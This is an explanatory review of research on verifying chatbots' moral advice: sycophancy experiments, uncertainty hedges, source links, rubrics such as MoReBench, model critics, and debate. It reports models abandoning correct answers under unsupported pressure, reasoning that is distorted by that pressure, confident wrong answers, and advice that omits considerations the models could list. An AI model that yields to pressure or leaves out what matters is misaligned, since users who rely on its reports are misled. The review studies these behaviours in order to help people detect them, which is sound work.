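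Nothing in the second reply is false, and talking does help many couples, but the reply doesn't mention that she may leave. To find out whether models do this regularly, van Nuenen compared the top comments on 11,565 posts with advice from four inexpensive models, including DeepSeek v3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Van Nuenen used word lists to score how far the language in each set of replies favoured leaving over staying. The last column shows the average of the models' scores.

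| Posts | Number | Top comments | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| All posts | 11,565 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| All four models classified the problem as harmful | 891 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| At least 70% of the comments favoured leaving | 153 | 0.87 | 0.46 |

In the second row, the models' advice favoured leaving much less than the forum's did, even though the models had put these posts in categories such as boundary violations. This suggests that the difference does not come from a failure to identify the harm.

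The models' average score rose from 0.30 to 0.46 on the posts where the forum was most certain, staying at about half the human score, so the models did respond to clearer cases. Van Nuenen instead argues that their caution is uniform, because the gap between the human and model scores is widest on those posts. But the gap was likely to widen there because van Nuenen selected those posts for comments that favoured leaving.

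Van Nuenen stresses that the forum is a baseline for comparison, not a source of correct answers. Its voters reward blunt advice and often assume that the person has the money and somewhere to go. Researchers would need a firmer standard, such as professional guidance on domestic abuse, to call the models' omission a normative error. The comparison shows a consistent difference in what models recommend, which no single reply could show. It did not test whether users noticed or followed the advice.

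Zhu and Lazar found that leading models can list points from moral philosophers' rubrics that their ordinary answers leave out. The gap was larger for small models. Llama 3.1 8B's lists covered 86% of the experts' points, but its answers scored 54%. Someone reading one of these answers couldn't tell that the model could list the missing points.

Asking for a list of considerations might therefore reveal some of what an answer left out, but long, general lists may be enough to achieve high coverage, since a model with only 3 billion parameters covered 81% of the experts' points. The models' lists contained more unique points overall. However, in 100 cases selected for having many points that only the philosophers raised, the philosophers had more points about effects on careers, money or reputation (152 versus the models' 85), effects on institutions or the public (198 versus 135), and general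 duties and rights (101 versus 31). A user who asks for a list may therefore get plenty of sound advice about balance and practical steps but not the duty that matters in their case.

### What a changed answer reveals

Users who doubt an answer can easily challenge it. If the chatbot then changes its answer, they may conclude that the first one was wrong. That inference is justified only if the chatbot is more likely to abandon wrong answers than right ones.

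Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, gave two-option questions to nine models, ranging in size from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o, and collected 972,000 responses. The models answered each question once without pressure and again after a note claiming, without giving a reason, that experts or a majority favoured one option. The strongest expert note said that "leading experts definitively state" that the option was the only correct answer.

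Let B be the rate at which a model abandons wrong answers when pushed towards the right one, and H the rate at which it abandons right answers when pushed towards the wrong one. After a challenge that leads to a change, the odds that the first answer was wrong are:

odds after a change = odds before × B / H

If the model stands firm, the multiplier is (1 − B) / (1 − H). When B equals H, both multipliers are 1, so the user learns nothing from either response.

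The table applies these formulas to the rates for the strongest notes. It assumes that the user initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the answer is wrong.

| Model and type of question | B | H | B/H | Chance first answer was wrong, after a change | Chance first answer was wrong, if the model stands firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine-model average, factual | 40.2% | 31.8% | 1.26 | 35% | 27% |
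| Nine-model average, moral | 36.8% | 37.1% | 0.99 | 30% | 30% |
| GPT-4o, factual | 20.9% | 6.4% | 3.27 | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-4o, moral | 15.3% | 13.1% | 1.17 | 33% | 29% |

Kim and Flanigan report average ratios of 1.58 for factual questions and 1.04 for moral ones. Their averages are higher because they calculated each model's ratio before averaging, which gives more influence to models such as GPT-4o. A change would raise the 30% chance to 40% with a ratio of 1.58, and to 31% with a ratio of 1.04.

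B and H are also a model's hit rate and false-alarm rate in detecting its own errors. GPT-4o's sensitivity (d′), calculated from these rates, is about 0.7 on factual questions and 0.1 on moral ones. However, three of the nine models abandoned right factual answers more readily than wrong ones, so a change of answer by one of them would be slight evidence that the first answer was right.

Even a selective model can leave users worse off if they always adopt its new answer. When 70% of first answers are right, the new answer is more likely to be right than the first only if B/H exceeds 7/3, or about 2.3. GPT-4o meets this condition on factual questions, but the nine-model average does not. At the average rates, users who challenged every answer and accepted every reply would drop from 70% accuracy to 60% on factual questions and 55% on moral ones.

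When Kim and Flanigan had the models write a sentence or two of reasoning before answering, both rates on moral questions rose to about 51%, so the models yielded more often without becoming more selective. When a model gave up a right answer, its written reasoning still reached the right conclusion in 35% of factual cases but only 16% of moral ones. A careful user could notice that such reasoning contradicts the final answer. In most of the other moral cases, the pressure had affected the reasoning too. For example, one model argued that staying up late to help your boss is morally acceptable because it is commonly accepted at work.

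Telling the models not to conform to outside opinion reduced B and H on moral questions to about 17% and 16%. The models became more resistant to outside opinion but not significantly more selective. Asking a model to argue against its own first answer may not help either. When Lee and colleagues tried this on their pairs of scenarios, the models answered "no" to both versions more often.

### How much depends on the moral answer key

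Kim and Flanigan took the right moral answers from ETHICS, a benchmark of labelled questions about everyday morality, duties, justice and virtues. They treat the labels as a reference point, not as moral truth. But the calculation requires more than a reference point, because B and H are meaningful to a user only if the labels separate good answers from bad ones.

There is reason to doubt that they did so here. The models' first answers matched the moral labels 50.3% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, and GPT-4o's matched 48.6% of the time. Even when at least seven of the nine models gave the same first answer, it matched the label in only about 51% of moral cases, compared with 78% of factual ones, according to the published counts. If the models had learned anything relevant to the moral labels, their shared answers should have matched them more often.

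The models may know very little about what these questions test, or the labels may be poor or may have lost their meaning when the researchers converted the questions into a choice between two options. Random labels would also make B and H equal, because the "right" and "wrong" answers would differ only by chance. The experiment therefore can't show that models lack selectivity about moral errors. A better test would use duties that a statute or professional code settles, and first confirm that the models usually get them right.

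The notes also came before the question, and the prompt did not include the model's earlier answer. A user who replies "I don't think that's right" mid-conversation may get a different response.

The models' instability does not depend on the labels. They changed about 37% of their moral answers when shown the strongest opposing notes, even though these contained no argument. The woman who cancelled on her brother has little reason to challenge a chatbot that clears her of blame, but she may well object if it tells her to apologise. If it then takes her side, she could mistake its compliance for an admission of error.

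## Aids for a user deciding whether to accept an answer

Users learn little by challenging a chatbot's moral advice if it abandons right answers as readily as wrong ones. Other aids may work better. Some help people notice that an answer needs checking, while others help them find a standard, compare the answer with it or decide what to believe. But an aid that leads people to reject right and wrong answers alike makes them more suspicious without helping them tell the two apart.

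Most experiments on these aids used factual questions, so it is uncertain how far their results apply to moral advice.

### Expressions of uncertainty

A hedge can alert users that an answer needs checking. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. People relied less on wrong replies and gave more accurate answers when the replies expressed uncertainty, especially in the first person ("I'm not sure, but..."). However, they may have become less ready to accept replies in general, including correct ones.

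Models also don't always hedge when they should. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that the models of the time seldom expressed uncertainty, even when they were wrong. When prompted to state their confidence, they were wrong in an average of 47% of their confident answers. People also relied heavily on answers whether or not these included an expression of certainty. Training may be part of the cause, because the people whose ratings shape models' behaviour tend to give lower ratings to text that expresses uncertainty.

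A hedge may also prompt people to look at a source. *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, by Sohn, Hong and Park, reports a pilot study in which six participants opened the source for 70% of ChatGPT's answers that began with "I'm not sure" and 30% of those that did not. With so few participants, the result is little more than a reason to run a larger experiment.

The evidence is less encouraging for moral questions. In Park and colleagues' planted-error experiment, hedged reasoning led to about as many error reports as neutral reasoning. This may be because an ordinary hedge doesn't identify what is in doubt. If a chatbot tells the woman who cancelled on her brother that she "may not have been wrong", she can't tell whether the doubt is about the facts or about what she owes him. "I don't know whether you had promised" would be more useful, because she would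 then know what to check.

### Explanations, sources and inconsistencies

Links to sources help users find a standard for judging an answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested links and explanations separately in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 US adults eight difficult factual questions, each with an answer from a fictional chatbot. GPT-4o wrote the text, the search engine Perplexity supplied the links, and half of the answers were wrong. The values of d′ and c below are calculated from the published rates.

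| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | 0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | 0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | 0.79 |

Without any aid, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Sources improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′) by about half a unit but hardly changed their general readiness to reject answers (c). Explanations mainly made people accept more answers.

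The sources may have helped mostly because some people read them. When participants opened at least one link, they rejected 37% of wrong answers and 18% of right ones, compared with about a quarter of each when they opened none. People who open links may also be more careful in other ways, so opening links may not explain the whole difference. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened one. The links were also real, relevant and mostly accurate, which users can't always assume.

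Contradictions in an explanation can help users notice that an answer is wrong. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment didn't measure how often people would reject a right answer because of one.

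Contradictions between answers, like the two "no" answers about the roommate, are harder to find because users have to ask more than once.

People who can search the web freely do not always check answers well. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions with answers from GPT-4.1, half of them wrong. Participants could search freely, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. Some checked every answer and others checked none, depending more on their existing views of chatbots than on the answer. Visiting more ordinary web pages did not predict accuracy. Consulting other AI tools did, but only when the chatbot was right, as one would expect if people mostly used a second AI tool to confirm the first.

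Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments in which searching online made people 18% to 22% more likely to rate false or misleading articles as true.

### The Penn State study

Chatbots can also offer a tool for checking their own answers. Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, tested this with 477 people who believed they were trying out a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a prepared list and received false information. One reply claimed that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. The assistant was either highly conversational or less so, and participants saw one of four versions of the screen:

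- no verification option
- a small icon warning that the information might be wrong
- a button that they could click to check whether evidence supported the reply
- the same kind of button, which they had to click to continue

People found false information more credible when the assistant was more conversational. The researchers attribute this to users having a weaker sense that they were dealing with a machine that lacks human intuition and judgement. A warning icon alone did not help. According to McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, credibility fell only among people who clicked a button, which nearly half did when they had the choice.

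Because every reply was false, the study measured only belief in wrong advice and can't show whether the button helped people tell wrong advice from sound advice. Clicking it might have made people doubt sound advice too. Those who chose to click may also have already been more sceptical, although this can't explain an effect among people who had to click. The button could report whether evidence supports a factual health claim, such as one about ginger. A similar button would be difficult to build for moral advice because it couldn't report, for example, whether a promise to a brother outweighs a tiring week.

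### Questions that prompt reasoning

A well-chosen question can help users check whether the reasons given for a conclusion support it. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023), 204 people judged the logic of socially divisive statements. One statement, shown in Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, was that government action can't bring about equality of opportunity because Britain had repealed its 2010 Equality Bill. The AI system asked whether the failure of one bill means that no other government action could succeed. People recognised flawed statements better with such questions than with no feedback or with explanations from an always-correct system.

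Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing a reasoning prompt on normative errors, because the flaws were invalid inferences. But the published summary reports an improvement only for flawed statements, and a pointed question might also make people doubt a valid argument. The question in the example also directs attention to one flaw and away from another. The bill in fact became the Equality Act 2010, which was still in force when the experiment took place.

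Socratic questions, which probe for missing information, did not significantly improve accuracy in a later experiment on factual claims. In *It Matters How You Say It*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) had 98 people judge 40 claims as true or false, then offered them advice in eight styles. The researchers wrote the advice themselves, using correct information from Wikipedia. Step-by-step explanations raised accuracy by about 22 percentage points. People took about 18 seconds longer with the questions than with a plain statement of the evidence. Each style had only five claims, so some of the differences between styles may come from the claims themselves.

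The two results are compatible. People can work out for themselves that one failed bill doesn't mean every other policy will fail. But someone who reads that Phil Knight founded the sportswear company ASICS, and is then asked how Nike and ASICS are connected, needs to know something about the two companies to spot the error. Questions may therefore work well on moral answers when they draw on convictions people already have, as "Would you want to know about the brakes if you were buying the car?" does. Questions are unlikely to help a patient who doesn't know that a fever during chemotherapy is an emergency.

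### Judging before seeing the advice

Users can also commit to their own answer before they see the chatbot's. This gives them something to compare the advice with and stops the advice from shaping their first impression. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper proposing a defence against manipulative chatbots, reviews research on such "cognitive forcing", which interrupts automatic acceptance. According to the paper, cognitive forcing in one-off decisions reduces reliance on bad advice more dependably than explanations do.

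Cognitive forcing doesn't always work. In an experiment where 373 participants assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence, three kinds of forcing failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among participants who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* (2026), a study of the roles that people assign to language models, cites evidence that forcing can make people more inclined to follow a machine.

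Researchers have largely not tested whether people are less influenced by advice on moral questions if they form their own judgement first. In the second laptop experiment by Landes and colleagues, people answered a dilemma before they saw the advice, and the advice still shifted their judgements. No group saw the advice first, so answering beforehand may have partly reduced its influence.

A prior judgement is also less useful when people are not honest with themselves. The woman who cancelled on her brother would probably write "I did nothing wrong", and the chatbot's agreement would then look like independent confirmation. Before asking, she might do better to write down what her brother would say, because that would put the promise and the lost shift back into the story, and her own verdict might leave them out.

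### Opposing arguments and rewards for accuracy

A chatbot could instead present the best argument on each side. This might help users notice an omitted consideration and would show them that the chatbot can argue for either conclusion. Sabouri and colleagues mention earlier research in which debates with AI encouraged more critical thinking than passive prompts did. In their own experiment, advice that raised competing interpretations did not significantly improve accuracy, and participants ranked it among their least favourite styles. Those interpretations were brief doubts about facts rather than developed arguments about what someone ought to do. One was that a baseball player from Georgia might have been born in the country of that name.

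Listing arguments for and against in two columns of equal length suits a hard decision, such as a family's choice about a care home, but it would make an easy question look open, such as whether a seller may hide failing brakes from a buyer. An experiment would need both easy and hard cases to test whether the columns make people lose confidence in judgements they had right.

Money is a simpler way to encourage checking. The experiments on film trivia showed that a small reward can make people slightly more willing to say "I don't know". But Yazan and colleagues also paid their participants for accuracy, and many still accepted wrong answers. Paying people only for the errors they catch would encourage them to reject everything, so a sensible scheme must also reward correct acceptance. Outside an experiment, nobody could pay the woman for judging her quarrel correctly, because there is no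 answer key.

### Checking a moral answer in four parts

Aids designed for checking facts need adapting for moral questions, because a source can confirm that a rule exists without showing that it applies or outweighs another duty. Users can therefore separate an answer into four parts: the facts, the rule, how the rule applies to the facts, and how the result weighs against everything else that matters.

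Suppose the man with the failing brakes had them repaired, told his colleague about the fault and sold her the car in his driveway in an EU country. Six days later she has found a car she likes better and wants her money back, but he has spent it. A chatbot tells him that he must refund her and links to an official page on consumer rights.

| Part | What the chatbot writes | What he checks it against | What he finds |
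|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | She bought the car six days ago. | His own records | Correct |
| Rule | Consumers have 14 days to return goods bought at a distance from a trader. | The linked page | Correct |
| Application | Fewer than 14 days have passed, so she has a right to return the car. | Each condition in the rule | Wrong, because he isn't a trader and they made the sale in person |
| Weighing | Her right matters more than the trouble a refund would cause him. | His own convictions and her interests | Reasonable if she had the right, but she doesn't |

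If he had only checked the link, he would have missed the error, because the rule is genuine and the chatbot quoted it accurately. He can find the error only by checking the rule's three conditions one at a time, since the chatbot considered the deadline but ignored the other two.

After finding the error, the seller still has to decide what to do. This rule doesn't require him to refund his friend, but he may still want to take the car back for the sake of the friendship. Official pages don't cover how to weigh the friendship against his need for next month's rent.

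The four-part check is untested, but some related evidence supports it. *AI Watchdog* describes an experiment in which splitting a data analysis into editable steps and assumptions made it easier for users to verify the result. The same review reports five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice only when checking them took less effort than solving the task alone. Dividing an answer into parts should make the facts and the rule easier to check. It will save less effort on the weighing, which users largely have to redo themselves.

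Errors like the chatbot's mistake about the refund are easy to miss even when everything needed to find them is on the screen. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people AI-written plans for everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock. The planted errors broke a stated requirement, although the facts in the plan matched its sources. For example, one plan proposed a lock that would take two weeks to arrive when the user needed it installed within one. People who received the plans without preliminary questions made a request that named the error for only 38% of the flawed plans.

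Users may find it even harder to spot a claim that contradicts its source. In a pilot with 21 people, six found a broken requirement and only one found a claim that contradicted its source. If the same is true of moral advice, a chatbot could help by listing a rule's conditions beside the user's facts instead of only linking to the rule.

The check can miss what an answer leaves out, such as the promise the woman never mentioned. Users therefore need to ask what facts the other person would add. To notice a missing rule, such as the need for urgent care with a fever, they may need help from someone who knows the subject.

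### Models that decline or ask questions

Some researchers would rather stop models from giving moral recommendations. Science Media Centre Spain's *Reaction* (2023) reports that Krügel and colleagues proposed this after their first trolley experiments. They later found that bare recommendations are about as persuasive as reasoned ones. This strengthens the case for their proposal, because it suggests that a chatbot would have less influence only if it withheld the recommendation itself.

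Krügel and colleagues themselves raise the main objections to having chatbots decline moral questions. A chatbot may fail to recognise a moral question, because such questions are part of many ordinary decisions. If it did recognise them all, it would have to decline so often that it would be "fairly useless". Declining does the most harm to people who need a clear answer, such as a patient with a fever or a woman whose husband controls where she goes. Refusing to tell them what to do could be worse than occasionally telling someone the wrong thing. The case for declining is therefore strongest on questions where informed people disagree, and even then a model can supply the facts and the rules.

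A gentler alternative is for the chatbot to ask questions. In *The Maieutic Machine*, Rossi appeals to Socrates, who helped people think by questioning them instead of giving them answers. If a chatbot asked the woman whether she had promised to babysit, it would at least get the information it needed.

But questions can steer people too. Teng and colleagues shifted moral ratings with a chatbot instructed to present itself as a neutral coach. To make a rating harsher, the chatbot was supposed to raise more serious ethical considerations "through questions and comparisons", without judging the user. People who believe they reached a conclusion themselves may be less inclined to check it.

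Answering a model's questions beforehand can also make people less careful with its answer. Half of Zheng and colleagues' participants first answered two questions about their preferences, such as whether they wanted to install a lock themselves. They then accepted 76% of sound plans and 52% of flawed ones unchanged, compared with 61% and 39% among participants who were not asked anything. Sensitivity (d′) was similar, at about 0.7 with questions and 0.6 without, but c rose from 0 to about 0.4, which means people became readier to accept plans. These estimates are rough because participants could also ask for changes out of personal taste.

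Participants were more likely to accept an error in a part of the plan they had answered a question about (60%) than an error elsewhere (43%). This is worrying for moral advice, because a chatbot that asks the woman about her tiredness and then mentions it sympathetically may seem to have understood the whole quarrel.

### Ethical literacy

Krügel and colleagues also argue that users need digital literacy, meaning a basic grasp of how chatbots work, and ethical literacy. In their view, many people are open to a chatbot's moral advice because they lack a firm ethical stance. The published version of the paper, *Justification optional*, says more cautiously that protecting users "may" require both kinds of literacy.

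There is some indirect evidence that digital literacy helps. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who knew more about chatbots were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong and not significantly less accurate when it was right, which is the pattern an effective aid should produce. However, the questions were factual, and the experiment did not randomly assign people to learn about chatbots. Knowing that advice comes from a machine is not enough, since participants in the trolley experiments knew this and followed the advice anyway.

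The proposal for ethical literacy included no test, and no published experiment seems to have tested whether teaching people ethics helps them catch more errors in a chatbot's advice. Firm convictions might make people harder to influence without making them better judges. For example, a seller who firmly believes that buyers should look after themselves will reject good advice to mention faulty brakes. Training in how to find omissions and apply rules seems more promising than training that only strengthens existing views.

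A test could randomly assign people to a short course in ethics, a course on how chatbots work, or no course. Some weeks later, they would read moral advice on unfamiliar cases, half of it sound and half with planted errors. If the ethics course works, people who took it should reject more of the flawed advice than the other groups do and still accept the sound advice, including advice they would rather not hear.

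## Methods for reviewers who assess many answers

A user decides whether to accept one answer, while a reviewer may have to score hundreds, often by a standard that someone else chose. A hospital might ask nurses to check a chatbot's replies to patients, or a company might pay people to rate a new model's moral advice before release. Unlike a user asking about their own conduct, reviewers gain nothing from a flattering answer, and they can compare several answers to the same question. But they get tired, they usually know nothing about the case beyond what the user wrote, and they have to record why each answer passed or failed so that someone else can check their reasoning.

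A mark out of ten doesn't record the reviewer's reasons. If one reviewer gives an answer 8 and another gives it 4, the scores don't show whether the second reviewer found an error or disliked the tone. With a rubric, reviewers answer separate yes-or-no questions instead of scoring their overall impression.

### Writing and scoring a rubric

*MoReBench* required experts to write a rubric of at least 20 criteria for each scenario. Each criterion had to be objective, fit the particular case and test only one thing. The experts sorted the criteria into five groups: identifying the relevant considerations, reasoning clearly, explaining how the considerations interact, helping the person act, and avoiding harmful or illegal advice.

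An answer scores 100 if it meets every criterion with a positive weight and none with a negative weight, and 0 if it does the reverse. A simple formula with this property is:

score = 100 × (weight of satisfied criteria / total weight)

The formula ignores minus signs, and an answer satisfies a negative criterion by avoiding the fault it describes.

In one of the benchmark's scenarios, the user leads a research team near a Himalayan summit. Alex, a climber, is mildly confused and slow to react, which may be signs of early altitude sickness. Maya, the team's physiologist and Alex's close friend, says she can monitor the symptoms. If the team turns back, it will lose years of funding as well as data that might help patients who lack oxygen. If Alex gets worse, a rescue would be nearly impossible.

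Suppose a chatbot replies: "Push on. The data could help many patients, and your funding depends on it. Maya is an expert and will watch Alex closely. If Alex gets worse, stop and call for a rescue." Both this reply and the short rubric below are invented.

| Criterion | Weight | Satisfied? |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises that Alex could get worse | +3 | Yes |
| Takes into account that a rescue would be nearly impossible | +3 | No |
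| Mentions the data's possible medical value | +2 | Yes |
| Asks whether Maya can judge the risk impartially | +2 | No |
| Explains why the benefits outweigh the danger to Alex | +3 | No |
| Gives a concrete next step | +1 | Yes |
| Suggests hiding Alex's symptoms from the team | −3 | Yes (avoided) |

The reply satisfies criteria worth 9 points out of 17, so it scores 53 out of 100. A quick reader might find it sensible because it includes a precaution, but checking it against the second criterion shows that the precaution is worthless. Reviewers can't see this from the total, so they should keep the separate results, and they could fail any answer that misses a criterion with a weight of 3. A chatbot that refused to answer would still score 18 for avoiding the fault in the last row.

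This rubric is neutral on whether to push on, and a doctor might object to that. Confusion at high altitude can be a sign of swelling in the brain, and the standard advice for that is to descend at once. If that advice applies, pushing on is a normative error and the rubric needs a criterion for it. Before writing a rubric for a dilemma, reviewers should check whether a professional rule already settles it.

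Small differences in how a criterion is worded can change the results. Zhu and Lazar matched 5,181 pairs of criteria, one written by a person and one by a model, that made the same or nearly the same point. When a judge model scored the same answers against both versions, they met the human version 81.4% of the time and the model's version 89.4%. The human versions often contained extra demands, such as requiring a solution to be both suitable and humane. If an answer fails a criterion like that, the record doesn't show which part it failed.

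Two human experts who applied the benchmark's rubrics to the same answers agreed well, with a kappa of 0.75, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The rubrics also separated reasoning that experts had deliberately written to be poor, middling or good. But Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored within a point of GPT-5.4. Zhu and Lazar take such results as a sign that small models are better at moral reasoning than people thought, but answers may score well mostly by mentioning the right points. Zhu and Lazar say the rubrics cannot test whether an argument is valid.

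### Who should review

*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) compared three groups of raters: 18 experts (13 academics, four pastors and a rabbi), of whom 17 responded; 69 MBA students; and 100 people recruited online. The raters read dilemmas from a set of 20 that had appeared in Kwame Anthony Appiah's advice column. Each dilemma came with advice from Appiah, from GPT-4 imitating him, or from both, and the raters did not know who had written what.

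Some raters scored single pieces of advice for usefulness from 1 to 7, and the average scores for Appiah and GPT-4 did not differ significantly. Others compared advice from both and chose the more useful piece. The online group chose GPT-4's advice 59.6% of the time, the experts 55.5% and the MBA students 51.3%. Only the online group's preference was statistically significant, though just 11 experts made this comparison.

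These ratings measure perceived usefulness. They can't show whether experts find more errors than other people, because the researchers planted no errors and did not establish whether any of the advice was wrong. Appiah and GPT-4 may both have given sound advice throughout, leaving no errors to find. Or GPT-4 may sometimes have given bad advice, and the experts either missed it or noticed it but found just as much to dislike in Appiah's.

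According to Knowledge at Wharton, Appiah said GPT-4 did well because it was persuasive and had found a "cultural average". Advice close to the average opinion should please most raters, even when that opinion is mistaken.

A second experiment, with 642 people recruited online, gives reviewers a good reason to hide the source of an answer. Participants who did not know the sources found GPT-4's advice more useful than Appiah's 53.7% of the time, compared with 46.8% for those who knew. Both groups read the same texts, so the difference comes from the labels.

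To find out who should review, researchers could give similar groups advice with planted errors and ask them to mark what is wrong. Physicians resisted wrong diagnoses better than laypeople did, but nobody seems to have tested whether philosophers or clergy resist wrong moral advice.

### Spotting a moral issue and judging it

Reviewers have to notice a moral issue before they can judge how an answer handles it. Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, compared nearly 700 human annotators with Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick on more than 100,000 tweets, news extracts and Reddit comments. The annotators and models marked which of five moral values each text expressed: care, fairness, loyalty, authority or sanctity. The figures for d′ and c below are rough because they come from averages over all five moral values and all the collections of text.

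| | Moral content missed | Content wrongly marked as present | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 52.7% | 10.1% | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Models | 19.4% | 16.1% | 1.9 | 0.1 |

The models were better at distinguishing texts with moral content from texts without it. They also had a lower threshold for marking a text as moral, which explains why they had more false positives.

However, there was no independent answer key. The annotators often disagreed, so Skorski and Landowska inferred the likely truth from the pattern of their answers, giving more influence to annotators who seemed reliable. Suppose that 30% of texts express care, and that each of three annotators marks half of these texts and 10% of the others. If two of the three mark a text, the odds that it expresses care are:

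(0.3 / 0.7) × (0.5 / 0.1)² × (0.5 / 0.9) ≈ 6 to 1

If only one marks it, the odds are about 2 to 3. The calculation assumes annotators make mistakes independently. If they all tend to overlook the same kind of moral content, that content will be missing from the estimated truth too.

Recognising a moral issue is easier than judging it correctly. One Reddit commenter told a cat's owner to report the cat's theft to the police and criticised them for waiting a week. No human annotator found moral content in the comment, but Claude marked care, fairness and authority. Even if all three labels are right, a reviewer can't judge whether the criticism was fair without knowing why the owner waited.

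Words such as "theft" often show that a text raises a moral issue. A judgement also depends on whether the facts are true, whether a duty applies and how much that duty matters. The text may leave out something relevant, such as a woman's promise to her brother.

### Models as first-pass critics

Because models detect moral issues that people miss, reviewers might have a model screen the answers first. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 answers contain an error, and that the model flags 80% of the flawed answers and 16% of the sound ones. Reviewers would then have to read only 224 answers, but 20 flawed ones would go unflagged. If they also read a random tenth of the unflagged answers, they could expect to find two of those 20. The model may well perform worse than this on real moral errors, since judging an answer is harder than spotting an issue in it.

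One known weakness of models is that they react to offensive words more than to meaning. A model may reject a call to shoot immigrants but accept a suggestion to donate a boat so that they can go home. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Diagnose and Correct Moral Errors in Large Language Models*, trained three small models to look for the implied meaning. For replies without obvious offensive words, the models learned to work through these steps:

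1. Identify the actions that the reply mentions or implies.
2. Work out the consequences of those actions.
3. Connect the consequences to moral values such as care or fairness.
4. Agree or disagree with the reply on that basis.
5. If they disagree, revise the part that caused the problem.

Chen and colleagues report that their method corrected faulty replies better than the alternatives they tried, including ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Its steps would make a reasonable checklist for a critic of moral advice. But the tests covered stereotypes, toxic language and attempts to obtain harmful output, so they don't show whether the method would catch advice that overlooks a duty to a brother. The small models may also have learned to justify verdicts more than to reach them, because a larger model wrote their training examples after being given the correct verdict and asked to explain it.

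A critic may also share blind spots with the model that wrote the answer, as Claude may have done when it rated its own conversations. If the model overlooked a duty because its training material rarely mentioned it, a critic trained on similar material will probably overlook it too, so the critic's approval adds little evidence that the answer is right.

People and models tend to overlook different things. In the 100 cases where Zhu and Lazar compared rubrics in detail, they counted 185 points about deception or manipulation that only the models had raised and 23 that only the philosophers had. For general duties and rights, the philosophers had more such points than the models. A reviewer could therefore merge a person's rubric with a model's and then delete the points that don't matter.

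Models may be more dependable when they only check whether an answer meets a given criterion. *MoReBench* uses OpenAI's GPT-oss-120b for this. Measured against human graders, the model's lowest F1 score in any category was 76 out of 100, where F1 falls if a judge misses things or raises false alarms. GPT-5 scored 77 but cost about 80 times as much. Both made enough mistakes that a person should confirm any check that decides whether an answer passes.

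A critic's confidence does not reliably show which of its checks need confirming. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes an automated judge that accepts a verdict when it is confident and passes the case on when it is unsure. The researchers found that the judge made some errors confidently, including on pairs of answers with deliberately misleading style. They conclude that no automated judge should make consequential decisions alone.

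### Debate before a human judge

Another method is to have two models argue opposite sides before a human judge. The judge may recognise an error when one model points it out in the other's argument, even if they would not have found it on their own.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people in the US to judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true, both before and after questioning two GPT-4o debaters. Half of the judges held mainstream views about the disease and half held sceptical ones. In other sessions, the judges questioned a single GPT-4o adviser, which argued for a randomly assigned side.

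*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes similar experiments with 507 people in total. Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic airliners. About half the judges started with a false belief about the topic, which helps explain why initial accuracy was low.

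| Experiment | Method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

These two experiments measured whether people could tell true claims from false ones, and debate helped in both. In the second, final accuracy was still only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing.

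Debate can protect against errors that judges make with a single adviser. According to Rahman and colleagues' published counts, judges with a single adviser rejected 37% of its wrong positions and 16% of its right ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.7. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of single-adviser sessions and 8.6% of debates.

Neither study tested moral claims. Rahman and colleagues gave the debaters reference sources, and the debaters most often responded by presenting conflicting evidence. This should also work for the parts of a moral answer that depend on facts or rules. In the refund example, an opponent could point out that the seller isn't a trader. Debaters have less evidence to offer when they disagree about how much a friendship matters. Like a two-column list of arguments, a debate could also make an easy question look open.

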